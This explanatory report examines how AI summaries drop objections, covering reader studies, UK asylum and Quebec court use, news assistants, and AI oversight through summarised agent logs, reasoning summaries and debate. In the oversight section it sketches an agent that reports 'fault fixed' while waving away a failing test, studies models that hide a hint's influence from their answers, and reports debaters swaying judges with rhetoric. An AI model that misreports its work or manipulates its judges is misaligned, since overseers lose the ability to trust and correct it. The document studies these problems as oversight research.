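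*Slip through the chat* describes an experiment in which 180 people read articles about a shoplifting case, funding for drug development and Thai politics. Some then read AI summaries and others discussed the articles with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and some of the chatbot conversations included false information. People who talked to the misleading chatbot were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as those who read only the articles. Misleading summaries had far less effect, which suggests that false information from an AI distorts memory more in conversation than in a summary.

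### Whether readers check

People corrected their opinions after reading the source, but an AI summary makes them less likely to read it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis, which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results. The summary also has the most influence when people read it first.

*Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* reports an experiment that randomly varied the kind of summary users saw on a real video site. Summaries that recapped the facts reduced viewing of both science videos and videos on history and the humanities, because people used the summaries instead of watching. Summaries that held back key details to arouse curiosity increased viewing of the history and humanities videos but reduced viewing of the science ones.

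People don't necessarily lose anything by skipping a video, since summaries are meant to save time. But the result on science videos should concern designers. A summary that mentions "three objections" without saying what they are might send some readers to the source, but people looking for information may give up.

Few people wanted more information, even when the summary openly contradicted the reviews. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had all they needed to decide, and 89.3% of the answers were yes when the summary agreed with the reviews, compared with 80.6% when it contradicted them. The question was optional, and people may have felt that the reviews settled the matter. But someone who has only the summary won't see a contradiction, and will have even less reason to look further.

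Expertise offers limited protection. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with experience in machine learning to assess abstracts of papers from their field. More than 80% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Each paper had three abstracts: the original, one that a small Llama model wrote from the full paper, and the original edited by the same model.

The experts couldn't reliably tell who had written each abstract, though they were confident in their answers. They rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and gave the worst overall ratings to those the model wrote by itself. Who they thought had written an abstract also influenced their ratings, whether or not they were right.

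These ratings are weak evidence of fidelity, because the experts compared the abstracts with one another and not with the papers. An abstract that dropped an important limitation could still read clearly and seem trustworthy, so asking experts whether they trust a summary is a poor substitute for having them check it against the source. The study also does not show what judges or legislators would do with a summary in their own field, where they might know which objections to expect.

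### What readers gain

Many people who read a summary would otherwise read nothing. Few people outside a court case will read the full judgment, but the best of the small models that Elaraby and Litman tested conveyed most of the important facts in a far shorter summary. Someone who learns who won and some of the reasons is better informed than someone who never opened the judgment, even if the summary omits an objection, as long as they don't mistake the summary for the whole argument.

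Shorter texts can also be easier to learn from. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who read summarised texts remembered more than those who read the full versions, and were better at applying what they learned to related subjects. This is plausible for the car-ban argument too, because someone reading a long consultation report may forget the shopkeepers by the last page, but will probably remember all of a three-sentence summary.

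The benefit of AI summaries depends on the reader. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of psychological research, reports a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people with good reading comprehension understood less from AI summaries than from the original text. The suggested explanation is that the summaries left out details needed for a good understanding. Judges and researchers are mostly skilled readers, so they may lose more than the general public when a summary replaces the source.

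*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared ways of making notes on a document, from writing them unaided to having AI write a summary. People who did more of the work themselves did not score higher on comprehension, although earlier research had suggested they would. Most participants preferred more help from AI. With only about 32 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference in comprehension. Participants also had the document in front of them, so the AI's notes supplemented the source rather than replacing it.

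Being able to ask questions may help as well. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language research summaries, some written by humans and some by an AI they could talk to. They understood more with the AI, although its summaries were shorter (285 words on average, compared with 398). The comparison doesn't separate the quality of the AI's writing from the benefit of the conversation. A reader who suspects a summary is one-sided could use such a system to ask who objected and why. In *ReLay*, though, people who sent more messages didn't clearly gain more than those who sent fewer.

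## AI summaries in official and public use

Asylum caseworkers in the UK read AI summaries of interviews, courts in Quebec let judges use AI summaries within narrow limits, and many people get their news from summaries by chatbots and search engines. Researchers and officials have checked some of these summaries, mostly for inaccurate statements and seldom for missing objections.

| What the AI summarises | Who reads the summary | Is the source at hand? | What checkers looked at |
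|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum interviews (UK) | The caseworker who decides the claim | Yes, and caseworkers must read it | Mainly usefulness and factual consistency |
| Court documents (Quebec) | Judges | Yes | No published check |
| Consultation responses (UK) | Officials and ministers | Yes, for officials | Whether the themes matched those that people found |
| Web pages and news | The public | Usually through links | Errors, sourcing and, in one test, missing context |

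### Asylum interviews in the UK

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to shorten interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026.

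An asylum interview is partly an argument. Suppose the interviewer points out that a man has given two different dates for his arrest, and he explains that one came from another calendar. A summary that included the discrepancy but not the explanation would make him look unreliable without stating anything false. A summary that omitted both would hide a doubt the caseworker needs to resolve.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which some caseworkers had an AI tool that summarised transcripts and a comparison group didn't. Caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases, and the comparison group logged 95. The tool cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Quality reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions from both groups and attributed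 none of the faulty decisions to the tool.

This is the best evidence that the summaries did no harm, but it doesn't apply directly to how the tool is used now. In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers now receive summaries that nobody has screened. The evaluation also doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed, so the comparison may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

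None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but shoppers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues often didn't notice how much a summary had influenced them. The Home Office used results from a survey that only 26 people answered. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Critics often cite the finding that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

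### What "failed" meant

Between April and July 2026, after the tool went into general use, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The other 19 were presumably flagged as doubtful, because the specialists sent both failed and flagged summaries to a second review. Of the 56 summaries in that review, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original sample. However, 45 failures and 19 doubtful cases would make 64 summaries for the second review, not 56.

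The Home Office explained how it marks the summaries in a reply to a freedom of information request, quoted by Illingworth. A summary fails if the specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid", or if it scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual accuracy. Relevance, another of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone doesn't make a summary fail.

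Omissions can still count indirectly, because a specialist might decide that a summary with large gaps was no use for orientation. Some of the 45 failures may have happened for this reason, and some of the 139 passes may have lacked important facts. Outsiders can't tell, because the department hasn't published the scores for each criterion. Even the relevance score is about facts, and wouldn't necessarily show whether a summary kept a claimant's explanation together with the doubt it answers.

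Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that failure rates of 22% and 15% are "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. In the pilot, technical specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or missing information, whereas the later reviewers were subject experts who also judged usefulness. The later rates show that the department's own experts reject summaries fairly often, but because the tests differed, the rise doesn't show that the tool has become worse.

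Open Rights Group also criticises the size of the sample, which it puts at 0.3% of all summaries. A random sample of 203 would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, however many summaries there were. The more serious problem is that checking so few summaries does almost nothing to stop faulty ones reaching caseworkers. If the sample was representative and the tool produced about 70,000 summaries in those months, more than 10,000 would have failed even at the lower rate. The department hasn't said how it chose the sample, and the 70,000 figure is a rough estimate from its caseload.

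### Whether anyone would notice an omission

Caseworkers have the transcript and must use it. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that they have to read all the evidence in a claim and can't use the tool to decide it (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, since a person can read two documents without comparing them. To keep the tool simple, the designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot's summaries, which made comparison slower.

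Illingworth goes slightly too far in arguing that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, and may have read faster because they already knew the outline of the case. But they may equally have skipped passages that the summary made seem unimportant, and the time logs don't show which happened. A caseworker who used the summary as a guide to the transcript would be least likely to look closely at what the summary omitted.

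The other safeguards are weak. A monthly quality check tests whether caseworkers read all the evidence, but not whether the summary was right. Caseworkers can report bad summaries by email. Seven reports arrived in four months, too few to be a plausible count of bad summaries given how many the specialists marked as failing.

Claimants would be the best people to spot a missing explanation, because they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. A lawyer commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that denying people the chance to correct such summaries may breach data protection law. Sending each claimant the summary along with the transcript would cost little and would test for omissions better than anything the department does now. Claimants would need a translation, though, and some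 would need a lawyer's help.

An independent inspection may follow. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspector asked campaigners for information while choosing subjects for the next year's inspections. The Home Office responded that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that it monitors the tools regularly, and that it will publish updated evaluations.

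Caseworkers have a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises official notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. These notes often matter to both sides of a claim, for example if they contain conflicting evidence on whether a region is safe. This tool does give references, and the Home Office designed it so that caseworkers still have to open the full note. In the pilot, users said 82% of their queries produced sufficient information and references. But a user can't reliably judge whether an answer is sufficient without knowing what the note contains. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the department had stopped testing this tool by August 2026.

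### Judges

Quebec's courts issued joint guidelines on AI in September 2026, months after the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a judgment had cited cases that didn't exist. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the guidelines allow judges to use AI to correct or translate text they have written, do some administrative work, and find information in specified sources. Judges may not use it to assess evidence, interpret the relevance of facts, or formulate their reasons.

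Quebec judges may ask AI for a summary if it is strictly descriptive, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). The summary can restate what was said, by whom and in what order, and the judge must be able to verify it against the source. Only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible.

This rule is hard to apply because every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to leave out is a judgement about relevance. Dropping one party's reply to save space, for example, means treating it as less important than what was kept. The text that best fits the rule would be closer to an index, with an entry and a page number for every submission. An index would help a judge find the arguments but would save less reading than a summary.

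Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, also calls the distinction unworkable, but his reason is that it rules out too much. He told Canadian Lawyer that AI's strength is pointing out inconsistencies, which a purely descriptive summary can't do. A judge might, for instance, want to know which of a party's arguments a draft judgment fails to answer. That would be a direct check for lost objections, but the guidelines tell judges not to give draft judgments to AI tools.

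Judges who follow the guidelines probably make few AI summaries. The courts have no approved AI tool. Judges can't enter their notes on a current case, and they can't enter documents from the parties without first verifying the contents, which might include hidden instructions to the model. No published test measures how well any tool summarises the parties' arguments for these courts.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, has become more encouraging about judges using AI. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), its first edition, opens with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. Eleven courts told *Canadian Lawyer* that the council's principles shape how their judges approach AI. The second edition, from October 2026, keeps limits on AI but encourages judges to use it. An appendix gives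 examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

Under the new edition, judges don't normally have to disclose their own use of AI, just as they don't disclose help from a clerk. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the duty of openness falls on the court, which should be ready to explain how it evaluated and approved its tools. A litigant could therefore learn that a court uses a summariser without learning whether the judge used it in their case.

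How much this protects litigants depends on what the evaluation covers. A court could truthfully report that its tool rarely invents facts without having tested whether the tool keeps both sides' arguments. Written reasons provide another check, because a party whose main argument goes unanswered in the judgment can complain on appeal. Asylum seekers can look for the same gap in a refusal letter, but both checks come only after the person has lost.

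### Consultations, and comparisons with people

The UK government's Consult tool analyses responses to public consultations. A model proposes a list of themes for each question, officials review the list, and the model then sorts the responses under the themes. In May 2025 the government reported that the tool's results in its first live trial were nearly identical to those of officials. The trial used more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers.

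Comparing the tool's sorting with people's can show which responses the tool failed to count under a theme. It is less useful for finding a rare objection that never became a theme. Officials reviewing the list of themes would have to notice that the objection was missing, and LLM judges do badly at that kind of task. In a consultation on the car ban, the tool and the officials could agree perfectly on which responses mention clean air or lost trade, while both miss the two people worried about ambulances. Counting the responses under each theme also doesn't show which arguments answer which others.

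Officials' strongest argument for such tools is that there is too much to read. People tire when they read thousands of responses or a 50-page transcript, and without an AI summary they may only skim. The Home Office wanted its summaries partly to reduce this strain on caseworkers and to remind them of a case they had put aside.

Evidence that summaries speed up a whole system is harder to find. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Saving 23 minutes on a transcript therefore needn't lead to faster decisions. The figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, because staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect them.

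An audit by the UN refugee agency, described by the Electronic Immigration Network, found that interview techniques varied widely and that many decision-makers lacked the skills to gather detailed and relevant information. This weakens the assumption that careful human work was the norm before AI. But the findings are about interviews, not summaries, and a summary can't supply an explanation that the interviewer never asked for.

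The Home Office pilot compared caseworkers who had AI summaries with caseworkers who had none, so it can't show whether AI summaries are better or worse than ones written by people. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, did make that comparison in early 2024, using public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know AI was involved gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available marks and gave 47% to those by Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They found that the model's summaries often missed nuance and relevant points. The size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems because Llama 2 is now so old, but the method would work equally well with a new model.

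### Search and news

Far more people read AI summaries of news and web pages than of court files. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. The summaries usually link to their sources, but they make people less likely to follow the links.

A 2026 analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, found that about one in nine claims had no support in the cited sources. An unsupported claim may still be true, and may have come from another page or from the model's training. The measure also can't detect one-sided selection, as in the benefits-only and harms-only summaries that Xu and colleagues tested.

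*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a broader test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 media organisations judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

The journalists also judged whether each answer gave enough context, which makes this the check most likely to catch a missing objection. A journalist who knows a story can notice that an answer about a new law leaves out the opposition to it. But the results don't give a rate for lost counterarguments, because missing context could also mean a missing date or explanation of how the law works. The assistants were answering questions rather than summarising one fixed text, and journalists may disagree about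 what an answer needed to include. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### What audits can and can't show

An audit of a tool in use covers what a laboratory test would miss. Researchers testing GPT-4o on sample transcripts wouldn't have learned that caseworkers rarely report bad summaries, or that a summary can pass the required standard while omitting important facts. Researchers also need the real instructions given to the model, which the Home Office has refused to publish. Illingworth therefore wrote a substitute and ran it a hundred times. This kind of experiment can show how much summaries of one interview vary, but the department's own instructions might produce better or worse summaries.

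In laboratory tests, researchers can know in advance which objections a text contains. They can plant an explanation in a transcript, move it or reword it, and check whether it appears in the summary. Auditors who start with the finished summary have no list of what it should contain, and tend to count the errors they can see.

The Home Office could combine the two approaches by having specialists read a random set of transcripts before seeing the summaries, and list every doubt the interviewer raised and every explanation the claimant gave. They could then check the summary for each item. Fox and colleagues found that working from a list helped a model detect omissions in medical notes, and it should help people too. At the speed of the pilot's comparison group, reading 100 transcripts would take about 120 hours, which is reasonable for a tool used across the asylum system.

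Public chatbots are harder to audit because their answers vary between users and from week to week. Metaxa and Engler therefore recommend asking the same questions daily or weekly and recording the answers, which would reveal changes that developers hadn't announced. They acknowledge that this would be expensive across many models, topics and languages. To detect lost objections, monitors would also need to list the main arguments on each question and update the list as the public debate changed.

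## Summaries and debates in the supervision of AI

People who supervise AI systems often can't read everything those systems produce. Models now work as agents, taking long series of actions with little human help. Pilditch and Voudouris (2026), in *Transect*, report that transcripts of this work can fill hundreds of pages, and that one evaluation of AI research skills generated almost 13 million tokens. Reading that much ordinary prose would take one person about four months of full-time work.

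These records contain arguments. Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a fault in a program. Its log shows that one test still failed and that the agent said the test was outdated. The report is a claim, the failed test is a counterargument and the agent's explanation is a reply. A supervisor who reads only "fault fixed" can't judge whether the explanation was sound.

Pilditch and Voudouris's software places a model's descriptions of an agent's behaviour on a timeline beside the recorded events, so that evaluators can check the descriptions against the transcript. Anthropic has used staged summarisation to monitor Claude's use of computers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, call this early research with room to improve.

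### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI developed the approach on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of training models on tasks that people can't easily check. Their version of GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, while the books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each stage shortened the text to between a tenth and a fifth of its length.

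People rated summaries from every stage, and the model learned from their ratings. They compared each summary only with the text it was made from, which took far less time than reading whole books. But if a first-stage summary dropped an objection, the person checking the second stage couldn't know the objection had existed. Every summary could pass its check even though the final one omitted the objection.

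On 40 popular books, the best model's summaries were on average much worse than those people wrote. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than the summaries from any single stage, and Wu and colleagues explain that errors "compound at each composition task". For example, the model was given only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and its summary described a proposal of marriage. Later stages would have to work from that error.

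A simple calculation shows how omissions could add up. Suppose that each stage keeps 90% of the objections it receives, and that surviving one stage makes an objection no more or less likely to survive the next. After three stages, the share left is:

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

Replies can disappear too. If each objection has one reply, and the reply has the same chances independently, the final summary will treat the pairs as follows:

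| What reaches the supervisor | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Objection and reply | 53% |
| Objection without its reply | 20% |
| Reply without its objection | 20% |
| Neither | 7% |

In a fifth of cases, the supervisor would see an objection that looked unanswered although the source had answered it.

The 90% is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence may well be wrong, since some objections are probably much easier to lose than others. If the model always drops the same tenth of the objections, all the losses happen at the first stage and 90% survive to the end. More generally, if an objection's chance of surviving is the same at every stage, but some objections have a better chance than others, more than 73% survive. But the losses then fall repeatedly on the same kind of objection, such as those a polite author puts in a subordinate clause.

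Later stages may also drop a larger share of the objections than earlier ones, because they shorten text that is already dense. If three successive stages kept 90%, 80% and 70% of the objections they received, about half of the original objections would survive.

Wu and colleagues also describe how small details scattered through a novel build up a feeling of love or resentment, though each is too minor for a chapter summary. An AI research agent might similarly note 20 times over several weeks that a measurement was slightly unstable. No daily summary would mention it, so this objection would be lost entirely at the first stage, whatever the average loss for other objections, and the final report could present the result as solid.

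Keeping the intermediate summaries lets a reader trace a surprising statement back to the original text. Finding omissions requires starting from the original, so supervisors could pick some objections from the raw log and follow each one up through the summaries to see where it disappears. This would also replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can show which objections a model considered and why it set them aside. Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The chain of thought raises the problem of ambulance access, assumes that the ban would exempt ambulances, and concludes that the city should ban cars. A summary that leaves out the ambulances also leaves out the assumption on which the answer depends.

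Users often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which examined companies' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI showed summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic had settings for showing the full text, a summary or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models showed nothing by default. Anthropic used to summarise less often. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, only about 5% of reasoning was long enough that a smaller model summarised it.

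Nobody appears to have measured whether these summaries keep the reasons against the chosen answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) makes the closest comparison. It found that the summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and sometimes distorted it, and one covered only how to format the answer. The shorter length doesn't show that the main objections were dropped, since a fifth of the text leaves ample room for them. Researchers could test this with open models, whose full reasoning is available, by marking every reason against the final answer and counting how many appear in a summary.

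The evidence is better on what models leave out of their answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's wrong opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
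|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had influenced it. The reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The word search is crude, because one of the words, "source", can easily appear for other reasons in thousands of tokens of reasoning. A visible answer is also not a summary, because nobody asked the model to report how it reached its conclusion.

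Showing people the full reasoning wouldn't solve the problem by itself. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read flawed reasoning seldom noticed missing steps and trusted it mainly when they agreed with its conclusion. The proposed explanation is that readers fill in the missing steps themselves, as they do with ordinary arguments.

A structured view may work better than either the raw text or a summary. *ReTrace* (2025) divided a model's reasoning into phases and displayed them as diagrams, with the original steps still available. When people estimated how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work, their typical error was 0.3 percentage points with the diagrams and 14.6 with the raw text. The groups were small, but such diagrams could show a supervisor where to look for objections while leaving the supervisor to judge which ones matter.

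### Why debate might help

If one model chooses what the supervisor sees, nobody has a reason to point out what is missing. To address this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers. A person or a weaker model decides which answer is right, and training rewards the model that wins.

Suppose two models debate the car ban before a judge who can't read the text. The model arguing for the ban has no reason to mention the shopkeepers' objection, but its opponent does. Once the opponent raises it, the first model has a reason to cite the trial result, which the opponent would otherwise leave out. The judge therefore hears the claim, the objection and the reply.

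Debate works only if the judge can tell a good reply from a bad one. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that mathematical results about debate treat human judgments as correct by definition, so they don't settle whether real judges are good enough.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The judge is in a similar position to someone reading a summary, since the adviser decides which parts of the source to mention. But consultancy is a harsher test than most summaries, because researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore be right half the time, however capable the adviser was. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024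 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and so became less accurate. It also notes that some researchers object to consultancy as a benchmark.

### Experiments with judges

The early results depended heavily on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2022, short debates about long stories didn't help judges who had limited access to the text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the source from the judges, who then did better with a debate than with one adviser. Many errors with one adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

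In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the source, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when no source was hidden, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. These results are encouraging for summaries, because someone who relies on a summary can't see the source either.

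Judges may benefit more from hearing both sides than from the exchange between them. One of the 2024 experiments also gave judges two separate advisers, one for each answer, and the results came closest to those of debate. Two one-sided summaries might therefore provide much of the benefit without rebuttals, though the judge would have to work out which arguments respond to which.

In two later experiments, people gave their opinion before and after hearing the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, and selected participants so that about half started with a false belief.

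| Experiment | Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues report partly reflects a low starting point, since people who begin below 50% have more room to improve. Their percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups of that size, the final nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

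Debate is less reliable for AI judges, which matters because developers increasingly use models to supervise other models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of using debate to score a stronger model's answers, but it also cites research in which every method of supervision became less effective as the supervised model grew stronger.

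### When rhetoric sways the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether presentation can matter more than truth in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They created 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model spoke three times, to describe the facts, make its accusation and answer the other model. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without reading the story, then chose the side they thought was right.

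In 64 of the 68 debates, one side kept returning to its opening point, used technical jargon, argued fallaciously or spoke at greater length. Neither side used these techniques in the other four. Liu and colleagues assigned the techniques to the correct side as often as to the wrong one. On average, the techniques moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to confirm an effect for any one technique.

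The figures for accuracy are more worrying:

| Debates | Correct side spoke first | Correct side spoke second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 41% | 51.5% |
| Plain only | 75% | 32% | 51.4% |

The overall figures can be calculated from the published counts. Even with no manipulation, people who read a debate did barely better than chance. Higher confidence did not mean higher accuracy either, since the most confident participants were right less than half the time. By contrast, Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61% for all judgments to 74% for the more confident ones.

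One good reply from defenders of debate is that the evidence for an effect of speaking order comes from only four stories, each run in a single order. Among participants who explained their choice, 72% and 66% were right on the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% were right on the two where it spoke second. The second pair may have been harder. Liu and colleagues say that they balanced the order, and they did so across the set, but they would have needed to run each story in both orders to separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

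There is a little evidence against that reply. Six language models also judged the plain debates, and they got eight of 12 verdicts right on the second pair, compared with five of 12 on the first. So those stories weren't harder for every kind of judge. But 12 verdicts are very few, and the stories people find hard may differ from the ones models find hard. If order does matter, supervisors can easily address it by showing the debate to different judges in different orders. Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders for this reason.

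The debaters also couldn't point out each other's tricks, a skill debate is supposed to reward. Each side answered a fixed statement of the other's position without seeing its actual words, so when one side began to use fallacies or jargon, the other side's speeches stayed the same. A live opponent might have pointed out the technique. Participants who correctly identified the side using a technique chose that side less often, 48% of the time compared with 63%, but spotting the technique didn't make them more accurate.

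Some of the influence may have been reasonable, because the longer speeches included an extra relevant reason with supporting facts, and a judge should give that some weight. Liu and colleagues also made the cases difficult by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty. They kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of the six language models and turned none the other way, so 8.6 points is probably more than the same techniques would achieve without selection. But training could also select for persuasive techniques, since it rewards whatever wins debates.

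The experiment can't show that debate is worse than hearing from a single adviser, because no group did that. The same techniques might work even better on someone who hears no opposing case. Liu and colleagues say debate isn't hopeless, despite the claim in their title that biases compromise it. They suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments.

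A checklist might help because a judge can overlook the decisive fact even when a debate presents it. In one story, about a stolen diamond necklace, a guest's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, but many participants focused on an innocent colonel's large coat pockets. Of the 34 participants who cited physical evidence to explain their choice, 29 were right, compared with four of the other 16.

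### Summarising the debate

Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words, so their judges did not need a summary. A debate about months of AI research might be far longer, and a busy supervisor would be tempted to use a third model to shorten it. That model would again determine what was left out, and the debaters could no longer object. Omitting the last reply could reverse the apparent outcome.

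The summary could also favour whoever spoke first, as the Claude models' summaries of parliamentary debates did. If human judges favour the first speaker too, the summary would add to their bias.

The supervisor would probably still get some of the benefit. A summariser is less likely to overlook an objection in a debate, where one side spends half the time on it, than in an ordinary text, where it may be a single clause that the author treats as unimportant. It would be more likely to miss small but decisive points, such as the heel marks.

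No published experiment appears to compare judges who read a debate with judges who read its summary. Until one does, a sensible precaution would be to let each debater see the summary before the judge does and add one sentence making a point it omitted. This would restore each side's incentive to supply what is missing, and the judge would have only two more sentences to read.
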